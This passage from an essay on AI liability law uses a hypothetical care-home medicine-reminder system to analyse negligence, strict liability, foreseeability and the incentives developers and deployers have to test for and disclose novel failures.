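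On Kahan's account, a developer that skips the reviews pays only for the $300,000 of harm they would have prevented. That liability is still large enough to make the reviews worthwhile for the developer. If the court excludes novel harm at the scope stage, the liability falls to $200,000 and the reviews are no longer worthwhile. On the older assumption, the developer would pay $600,000, or $400,000 without the novel harm, and would buy the reviews in either case.

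In *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability under the Negligence Rule*, Shavell (2024) proposes making something like the older assumption the law. A careless defendant would be liable for any harm that would not have happened without the activity itself. A speeding driver, for instance, would pay for an accident that would not have happened if he had stayed at home. Shavell argues that victims often cannot prove that care would have prevented their harm, which weakens deterrence. His rule would remove this obstacle, which Weil expects to defeat many claims over opaque models. It would also make careless developers pay for some harm that care could not have prevented.

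The next table shows the damages a developer would owe for skipping the reviews if the court finds the developer careless. The reviews are worth buying if those damages exceed $250,000.

| Rule under negligence | Liable only for harm the reviews would have prevented | Liable for all harm the system caused |
|---|---|---|
| Cause provable, all harm counts | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Cause provable, novel harm excluded | $200,000 | $400,000 |
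| Cause unclear, more-likely-than-not rule | $0 | $0 |
| Cause unclear, proportional liability | $300,000 | $600,000 |

If the court accepts increased risk in place of proof and awards full damages, a careless developer owes $1.5 million. That is out of proportion to its fault, but a developer can avoid the whole sum by spending $250,000. *Fairchild* applies full liability for increased risk under negligence, where it is therefore much less likely to ruin a useful business than under strict liability. Fixed shares also do less damage to incentives under negligence, because a careful developer pays nothing whatever its share.

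The disadvantage of negligence is that residents bear the $300,000 of harm that remains after the reviews. If the system earned only $400,000 a year, the developer would still make $150,000 after paying for the reviews and would continue to sell it, even though the system would cost society $150,000 more than it earned. For a learning system, the activity level includes how often the developer retrains it. A court can decide whether the developer tested an update properly, but it will rarely consider whether the developer should have released ten updates that year instead of fifty. Shavell (2008), in a later article also called *Liability for Accidents*, adds that negligence gives too little incentive for anything courts cannot easily include in a standard of care, such as research. A judge can require weekly log reviews, but can hardly say how much a developer should have spent on finding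 a better way to train its models. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do that research without a court having to specify it, as long as the damages include the harm the research would prevent.

### Deterring harm that nobody expects

All these figures assume that the developer knows the average cost of novel harm. According to Ben-Shahar, most economists who have written about *Palsgraf* defend the decision because the railway's guards did not have that kind of knowledge. Calabresi argued in 1975 that the threat of damages cannot influence someone who thinks an injury is impossible. The guards never imagined that a parcel wrapped in newspaper might hurt a woman far down the platform, so making the railway pay would have added legal costs without preventing the accident. Liability might also have led railways to spend too much searching for freak dangers.

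If the reminder system's developer has never considered novel harm, it will expect the reviews to save $200,000 whether or not it is liable for such harm, and it will not buy them. Extending liability to novel harm would only make it pay another $200,000 a year, plus legal fees, so limiting liability to foreseeable harm does not make the system less safe in this case.

However, a developer can expect surprises without knowing what they will be. Shavell, Landes and Posner all accept that liability for unforeseen harm can discourage an activity that people know to be full of unforeseen risks, such as giving a child a loaded gun. A developer that has retrained its system for several years will have seen it develop unexpected behaviour, and its insurer can estimate what the next instances will cost. The estimate need not be accurate. If the developer expects novel harm of just over $100,000 a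 year, half the true figure, the reviews still appear to save more than $250,000, so it will buy them. The economic defence of *Palsgraf* is therefore a poor fit for an experienced developer of learning systems, although it works well for a railway guard with a parcel.

Shavell himself later criticised the idea that excusing freak accidents is harmless. Courts may be unable to tell which accidents a company could have foreseen, and excusing them gives companies less reason to find out. He also notes that any accident is extremely unlikely if described in enough detail, so the argument could be used to excuse every defendant. This same level-of-description problem affects incentives as well as verdicts. A developer that expects courts to describe harm narrowly will expect to escape liability for much of the ordinary harm it causes, so it will have less reason to prevent that harm.

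Grady defends *Palsgraf* differently. He argues that any limit on liability weakens the deterrent against carelessness, so the limit must serve some other purpose. Nobody can avoid every lapse with reasonable effort, but courts treat each lapse as negligence because they cannot tell whether a person lapses too often. Limiting liability for the consequences stops companies from overreacting, for example by replacing good human inspectors with worse machines because courts judge machines less harshly. Courts extend liability further for reckless conduct, which is nearly always easy to avoid.

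On this view, it matters why the developer missed the night-time reminders. Grady would protect the sort of mistake a reviewer makes in overlooking one odd entry among millions, but his argument gives little protection to a developer that deliberately cancelled the reviews to save money.

### Empty pockets, court errors and unpaid benefits

The yearly averages don't show whether the harm is steady or comes as a rare disaster. Suppose the novel harm is a 1 per cent chance each year of a $20 million disaster, and the developer has only $5 million. The average harm is still $200,000 a year, but the developer's expected damages are only $50,000, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Even if the developer is liable for all the harm, the reviews now save it $200,000 on wrong doses and $25,000 on the disaster. That is less than the reviews cost, so the developer does not buy them.

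Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. It is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful developer avoids all damages instead of only reducing them. A developer that skipped the reviews would expect to pay $450,000 if it were liable for all the harm its system caused, which is still enough to make the reviews worthwhile. If it were liable only for the harm the reviews would have prevented, it would expect to pay $225,000 and would skip them. Lawmakers can also require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, make insurance compulsory, or hold a richer company liable if it has some control over the developer. Shavell thinks compulsory insurance works best when insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. An insurer could easily check whether the weekly reviews had taken place.

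Courts also make mistakes, which do more damage under some rules than others. If courts wrongly found a careful developer careless in a quarter of cases, it would pay a quarter of $1.2 million, or $300,000 a year, under full liability for increased risk, but only a quarter of $300,000, or $75,000, under proportional liability for the harm its system caused. A developer facing the larger sum might spend $200,000 on paperwork that helps persuade judges it was careful but prevents no injuries. Mistakes can therefore bring back both the crushing effect and the wasteful precautions that negligence otherwise avoids.

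Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability could drive a useful system off the market when its developer cannot charge for all its benefits. Suppose the system earns $500,000 a year and saves hospitals another $300,000 by keeping residents healthy. Its total benefit of $800,000 exceeds the $550,000 cost of reviews and remaining injuries, so it is worth having. But a strictly liable developer would pay more than it earns and withdraw the system, while under negligence it would pay only for the reviews and keep selling. Grady worries about the same effect on new safety technology. If early air bags had saved many lives but often failed because of assembly line mistakes, liability for the failures could have made them unprofitable. A government could instead keep strict liability and pay developers for the wider benefits, so that the product stays on sale and injured people are still compensated.

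### Developers and deployers

The calculations so far put all the liability on one company. If the developer and the care homes each paid half the damages for every injury, the reviews would save the developer only $150,000, and it would not carry them out. Shavell shows that strict liability has this defect whenever two independent companies share the damages. Negligence avoids it, at least if courts set the right standards, because a company that is careless while the other takes care pays all the damages. Under strict liability, a contract could solve the problem. The reviews would also save the homes $150,000, so they could pay the developer to do them, as long as they could check that it had.

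*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to consult an AI system and whether to verify its answer. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, which the doctor cannot observe. If the doctor is liable, she has the right incentive to verify, but the developer has no reason to invest because the doctor will not pay more for accuracy she cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the doctor may rely on the system too readily.

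In their model, making the doctor liable is better only when her checks are essential and liability leads her to make them. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need checks, the developer should be liable. Before then, improving the technology can still do harm, because a doctor may stop checking a system that still needs checks. The paper derives this result mathematically and does not test it on real doctors. The result still fits the reminder system well, because a care home can compare reminders with prescriptions but cannot easily see how its supplier retrains the software.

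### Does liability discourage invention?

Companies often warn that heavy liability will stop them from innovating, as Tesla did after the Benavides verdict. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses a simple model to show that the effect depends on whether the new technology is safer than the old. Let *H* be the expected cost to the company when its product injures someone. A new technology that reduces the probability of injury from 5 to 3 per cent then has an advantage over the old one of 2 per cent of *H*, or $200,000 if *H* is $10 million. Raising *H* makes safer technology more attractive and riskier technology less so.

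The evidence they review broadly supports this. In Viscusi and Moore's study of large American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984, companies with higher expected liability insurance costs spent more of their resources on research, except where those costs were very high. The link was mainly with research on products rather than manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were designing safer products. But a correlation over five years cannot rule out that innovative companies simply made products that were more expensive to insure.

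Galasso and Luo's study of medical devices covered 1985 to 2005, when some American states limited what patients could recover from doctors for losses such as pain and suffering. These limits were associated with an average fall of 15 per cent in medical device patents. The fall was largest in the fields where patients were most likely to sue, apparently because doctors had less need for devices that helped them avoid mistakes. The most valuable patents did not decline, so patients may have lost less than the overall fall would imply. The study concerned the liability of users rather than manufacturers. For AI, it suggests that making hospitals or care homes liable could increase demand for safer systems.

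A second study by the same economists shows the damage that badly placed liability can do. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Many suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

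Galasso and Luo compared patents for types of implants not involved in the lawsuits with patents for other medical devices. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. Implant patents then fell substantially relative to the others, and the gap widened over the next five years. This is stronger evidence than Viscusi and Moore's because the comparison group shows what would probably have happened without the lawsuits. It supports Shavell's warning about charging companies for harm they did not cause, though DuPont lost money to legal costs, not damages.

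Congress responded in 1998 by exempting suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or selling the implants. The publisher of an open AI model could be in DuPont's position if other companies fine-tune the model and the publisher earns almost nothing from their products. A similar exemption would protect the publisher but also remove its financial reason to fix faults that all those products inherit from the model.

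## Whether the tests reward finding and fixing new failures

So far, the developer of the medicine-reminder system has known roughly what its log reviews would cost and how much harm they would prevent. With a learning system, the developer often has to decide first whether to look for a failure that may not exist. Much alignment investment goes into such searches. A search costs money even if it finds nothing, and if it finds a failure, the developer also has to pay for the repair. A rule that makes companies careful about known dangers may therefore give them no reason to look for new ones.

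### Liability and the decision to look

The economic analysis of this problem begins with Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, which considers people who do not know how dangerous their activity is but can find out. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell showed that strict liability leads them to gather the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care. Shavell (2002) makes the same argument about care in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, and here it applies to a company's spending on research into its own risks.

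Shavell found that the result under negligence depends on whether a court considers only what the defendant did about the dangers it knew of, or also whether it should have found out more.

Suppose the developer is about to release an update. There is an even chance that the update contains a hidden failure, which would cause an average of $200,000 of harm if nobody fixed it. A test costing $40,000 would find the failure, and a fix would cost another $60,000. (The developer cannot fix the failure without finding it first.) Since it will need the fix only half the time, testing costs an average of

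$40,000 + ½ × $60,000 = $70,000

and avoids ½ × $200,000 = $100,000 of harm. Society gains $30,000 on average if the developer tests.

The table compares three rules, assuming that victims can prove what injured them. The last column adds $40,000 for the possibility that the test records will be used against the developer in other cases.

| The developer is liable for | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Expected cost if records add $40,000 |
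|---|---|---|---|
| Failures it knew about | $0 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| Failures that reasonable testing would reveal | $100,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| Harm that its update made more likely, whatever it knew | $100,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |

A developer liable only for known failures does not test, because testing could only create a duty to spend money on a fix. Under either of the other rules, it tests and saves $30,000. The last rule uses increased risk to limit strict liability. Under negligence, a court would still consider what the developer should have known when deciding whether it was careless.

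Negligence can also encourage too much testing. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that people may spend too much on information because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability. If the fix prevented only $80,000 of the $200,000 harm, testing would avoid an average of $40,000 of harm and would not be worth $70,000. But a court might find the developer careless simply because the fix was missing, and make it pay the full $200,000. The developer would then expect to pay an average of $100,000 in damages if it did not test, so it would spend the $70,000. The problem disappears if courts follow Kahan's account of the fence and charge a careless developer only for the $80,000 of harm that the fix would have prevented.

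### Risks too expensive to foresee

The second rule in the table resembles a proposal that Ben-Shahar calls "expensive foreseeability". Courts would exclude a risk only if it was too costly to discover, and would count the cost of discovering a danger as well as the cost of guarding against it. The hidden failure would not be excluded, because finding and fixing it costs less than the harm avoided. A developer could no longer defend itself merely by showing it had never thought of the failure.

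This is a better foreseeability test for learning systems than one based on what a reasonable person would have guessed, but a court could easily apply it badly. Imagine that the update might contain any of ten different failures, each with a 5 per cent chance of being present, and that the same $40,000 test looks for all of them. Testing still costs $70,000 on average and avoids $100,000 of harm. After one of the failures injures a resident, the developer points out that the chance of finding this particular failure was worth only

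5 per cent × ($200,000 − $60,000) = $7,000

and that nobody would spend $40,000 on that. It could make the same argument about each of the other nine and never pay for any of them. A court should instead compare the cost of the test with everything the test might have found. The level of description therefore matters here too, although the court now has to describe a search rather than an accident.

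The proposal also gives developers little reason to invent better tests. If the only available test cost $80,000, testing would cost $110,000 on average and would not be worthwhile, so the developer would owe nothing for the failure. If its engineers then invented the $40,000 test, the developer would be worse off, because it would have to start testing at an average cost of $70,000. A strictly liable developer would gain from the same invention, because its expected costs would fall from $100,000 to $70,000. The weak incentive is a serious disadvantage where testing methods are still immature, though outside researchers may invent the cheaper test anyway.

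### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Rane calls it a "foreseeability paradox" that the people best placed to foresee an AI system's failures have the least incentive to look for them. Ordinary users cannot be expected to foresee these failures, because they rely on instincts about human behaviour. For example, one image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. When Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes, which a person who talks as fluently would not normally do. Developers know that their systems behave strangely and can investigate, so Rane would give them a duty to do so and to publish what they find.

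OpenAI's research on emotional use of ChatGPT illustrates how a foreseeability test can weaken developers' incentives to look for new failures. If OpenAI had never studied the subject, an injured user would have less evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Rane does not measure how weak these incentives are.

Ramakrishnan explains how lawsuits make this worse. A company that investigates its products can use its records to show that it took reasonable care. But the same records may help claimants prove causation, and may show that the company knew of a danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Tesla's logs of 23 Autopilot shutdowns had this effect in the Benavides case, although the main problem there was that Tesla had done little about them.

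In the testing example, a 5 per cent chance that the records would lead to an extra $800,000 in punitive damages adds $40,000 to the expected cost of testing. The developer won't test if the added cost is above $30,000, so it releases the update untested and accepts an expected liability of $100,000, even under the two rules that would otherwise have led it to test.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability solves only part of this problem. Evidence of bad conduct can still increase an award, and a company that must pay whenever it causes harm has more to lose from evidence about causation. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it. If a criminal uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model it was. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers,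 they might have been able to identify it from the developer's logs. Publication could therefore reduce the developer's liability while increasing the danger. Under negligence, a jury might at least find that publishing the model was careless.

Developers of learning systems cannot avoid evidence as easily, because they need user data to train the next version. But they can still decide how long to keep the data and whether anyone checks it for signs of harm.

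Litigation can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls because claimants' lawyers investigated the defects. He adds that claimants have more reason to investigate a company's conduct when they must prove fault. It is hard to say whether lawsuits reveal more information about AI than the fear of liability suppresses, and he does not measure either effect.

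Insurance may weaken the incentive further. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may refuse even free information about its risks when it can buy insurance. If it doesn't investigate, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates and finds that its activity is unusually dangerous, it must pay more for insurance and precautions. It can't insure against the chance of finding this out, so a company that strongly dislikes uncertainty may decide not to investigate.

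This would not stop the developer in the testing example, at least before adding the cost of the records. Testing and fixing would cost it at most $100,000, which is also the fair price of insurance against the untested risk. The effect is more likely where a discovery would be ruinous, and more likely for a small care home than for a large AI company. Insurers can also restore some of the incentive by raising premiums after a claim, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle acknowledge.

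### Ways to make looking worthwhile

The most direct remedy is to require testing by law. Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that tort law was a better basis. He now thinks liability alone is not enough, because dangerous capabilities are emerging and some possible harms would bankrupt any developer. He would require developers to investigate their risks, and he would give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. Makers of drugs and chemicals already face such requirements. He says AI developers face no comparable regime, though he also cites laws in California and New York that require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents.

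A testing requirement applies even if the developer cannot pay damages or victims do not sue. But another common argument for regulation in Ben-Shahar's survey, that the government may know more about a risk than the company creating it, seldom holds for AI. A regulator cannot list failures nobody has discovered, but it could require a process, such as weekly log reviews, a gradual release of each update and access for outside testers. A single test before the first release would be of little use for a product that changes every few hours.

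Lawmakers could also penalise developers for avoiding knowledge of failures. Ramakrishnan considers extra damages for a developer that injures someone after failing to investigate, disclose the harm or employ independent evaluators. He also considers penalties for leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer uses, including personal liability for directors after a catastrophe. In the example with $40,000 of exposure from records, testing costs $10,000 more than not testing, so an expected penalty above $10,000 for not testing would restore the incentive to test. A larger penalty on the company would not strengthen that incentive for a disaster that already exceeds what the company can pay.

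Claimants may also be unable to prove that a test would have found the failure, and rebuttable presumptions help with this. If claimants could prove it only half the time, a developer that skipped testing would expect to pay $50,000, less than the $70,000 cost of testing. Presuming that the test would have found the failure would raise the expected payment to $100,000. Rane proposes that courts initially presume that AI behaves less predictably than people. A developer could rebut this with published analyses of its system's behaviour, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, data and code that others can verify, and a process for reviewing new uses. For a learning system, this evidence would have to cover the version that caused the harm, or at least show that the developer's method of updating was safe.

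Presumptions do not remove the danger that test records will increase punitive damages, but protected reporting could. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator does not normally use those reports to punish them. American federal courts also exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident if a claimant offers it to prove carelessness, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making repairs. A similar rule for AI might bar punitive damages based on a test report if the developer promptly sent the report to a regulator and fixed the failure. The cost of testing in the example would then return to $70,000, and testing would be worthwhile.

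The protection should be narrow. Victims should still receive compensation and have access to the logs of what the system did to them, and a developer that reported a failure but did not fix it should lose its protection. Otherwise a company could use reporting to hide the most damaging evidence against it. Presumptions and protected reporting work well together because developers then face more legal risk for remaining ignorant of failures and less for learning about them.

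In 1997, Ariel Porat and Alex Stein proposed another remedy, "liability for uncertainty." As Ben-Shahar describes it, when nobody can establish the cause of an injury, the person who created the uncertainty, or could best have prevented it, is liable. The idea explains why both hunters in *Summers* might have to pay, since each had either shot the victim or made it impossible to tell who did.

In a hypothetical case, a resident has a $300,000 injury, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the reminder system caused it. Records costing $10,000 would show whether it did.

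| Rule when the cause is uncertain | Expected cost without records | Expected cost with records | Does the developer keep them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More-likely-than-not | $0 | $130,000 | No |
| Proportional liability | $120,000 | $130,000 | No |
| Liability for uncertainty | $300,000 | $130,000 | Yes |

With records, the developer pays $300,000 in 40 per cent of such cases, or $120,000 on average, plus the cost of keeping them. Under proportional liability, it pays the same average amount without the records, so it saves $10,000 by deleting them. Of the rules discussed here, only Porat and Stein's makes the developer keep them. Their rule would cover cases of missing evidence that *Fairchild* does not, but a court should apply it only where records could have shown what caused the harm. If doctors cannot tell whether diabetes or a drug damaged a resident's kidneys, the developer did not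 create that uncertainty. The rule also rewards companies for storing private conversations, so lawmakers would need to limit what companies keep and for how long.

### What the developer and the deployer can each do

Some of these measures only the developer can take. Others depend on the deployer, here the care home.

| Task | Developer | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Test an update | Before release | Usually only after it arrives |
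| Retrain the system or restore an old version | Yes | Rarely, unless it fine-tunes the model |
| Limit use | Can block a use everywhere | Decides which residents rely on the system |
| Notice failures | Sees patterns across many homes | Sees what happens to each resident |
| Keep records | Model versions, settings and reminders | Prescriptions, doses taken and staff corrections |

The developer has a large advantage in finding rare failures. If a fault affects one reminder in 50,000, a home that sends 100 reminders a day will have one case about every 500 days. A developer serving 500 such homes will have about one case a day. But its logs may record only that a resident confirmed a reminder, while a nurse can see that the resident has become ill. The developer therefore needs reports from the homes to recognise which odd reminders are dangerous.

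If only one side is liable, the other side's ability to prevent harm is wasted, as in De Chiara, Manna and Singh's model of doctors using AI. Splitting liability in fixed shares weakens both sides' incentives, as it did for the log reviews. In the original testing example, the developer would test only if it had to pay more than 70 per cent of the damages. A contract to share the cost of the test would be hard to arrange among hundreds of homes, because each would prefer the others to pay.

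Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi propose "manufacturer residual liability" in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even though they took care. In the care home, this would give staff a reason to check reminders, since a careful home avoids liability. The developer would have a reason to look for hidden failures that careful homes could not prevent, because it would expect to pay for them. It would also include these costs in its price, which would discourage homes from using the system where the benefit was small.

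This seems the best of the three arrangements for unknown failures, because each company pays for what it can control. But if a careless home had to pay for every accident, including those its checks could not have prevented, the developer would escape liability for many hidden failures. If liability for more than 30 per cent of the expected harm shifted to careless homes in this way, the developer would stop testing. Courts should charge the home only for accidents that proper checks would have prevented. They should also expect developers to blame their customers often, as Tesla blamed McGee.

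A company further up the supply chain may be even better placed to investigate. Safety research on a widely used model benefits every product built on it, so no single buyer has enough reason to pay for the research. Ben-Shahar reports that Richard Delgado and Susan Rose-Ackerman made a similar point about other products, suggesting that holding whoever can best do the research fully liable may work better than dividing damages by probability. Full liability would suit a developer that sells access to its model, but not a publisher in DuPont's position that gives its model away.

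### When the deployer's fine-tuning causes the change

Suppose a chain of care homes fine-tunes the model on its nurses' notes to make reminders sound friendlier. The model stops warning residents not to take two pills to make up for a missed one, and several residents take two.

A foreseeability test would probably allow claims against both the developer and the deployer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless and nobody intends it. The developer could therefore have foreseen this kind of failure, and so could a deployer that had read the research or the developer's warnings. But foreseeability does not determine how they should share the damages, an objection Yao raised about AI agents generally. It is more useful to ask who should have tested the altered model.

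That will usually be the chain, which chose the data and knew how it would use the result. The developer may also have been careless if it sold fine-tuning as safe, gave no warning or failed to provide a reasonable safeguard. The developer's responsibility is greater if the fine-tuning happened on its servers, where it could have tested the altered model before letting anyone use it. If the chain downloaded the model and trained it privately, the developer had no such opportunity. European law draws a similar line based on who controlled the modification. A rule limited to known failures would again reward the wrong company, because a developer that had never studied the effects of fine-tuning could escape liability.

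An increased-risk test requires a comparison between versions. Assume that the original model causes two injuries in every 100,000 conversations and the fine-tuned one causes ten. With a safeguard that the developer carelessly left out, the fine-tuned model would have caused only four. If neither the fine-tuning nor the safeguard's absence prevented any injuries, the probability that each was necessary for a given injury is

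fine-tuning: (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 80 per cent

missing safeguard: (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60 per cent

The increased-risk test, used as a limit on liability, excludes neither company, because both made the injuries more likely. A claimant would not need the test as a substitute for proof of causation either. Both probabilities exceed 50 per cent, so a court willing to rely on such figures could find under the ordinary rule that each company's conduct was a but-for cause.

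Proportional liability is harder to apply, because the percentages add up to 140. At least four of the ten injuries required both the fine-tuning and the missing safeguard. Ben-Shahar describes the same difficulty with two fires. Separately, one has a 10 per cent chance of destroying a field and the other 20 per cent, but together they have a 50 per cent chance. Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold suggested dividing the extra risk equally. Critics replied that logic alone doesn't determine how to divide it, and David Kaye and Mikel Aickin would choose a division according to the incentives it creates.

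On that basis, each company should pay for all the harm it could have prevented. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed a version of this in 1991, under which each party pays the difference between the actual damage and the damage that would have happened without its activity. Their idea can be adapted to the fine-tuning and the missing safeguard. If each injury costs $50,000, the ten injuries cost $500,000. The chain would pay $400,000 for the eight injuries that would not have happened without its fine-tuning, and the developer would pay $300,000 for the six that the missing safeguard would have prevented. Victims would receive $500,000, and the state would keep the other $200,000 as a fine. Courts could not normally do this without legislation, but it would give both companies the full incentive to take care, which no division of $500,000 between them would do.

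Either calculation needs evidence from both companies. The developer has the original model and can build the missing safeguard, while the chain may have the only copy of the fine-tuned version and the notes it used for training. If the chain had deleted both, an expert could not measure the effect of the fine-tuning, and Porat and Stein's rule would make the chain bear the cost of that uncertainty.
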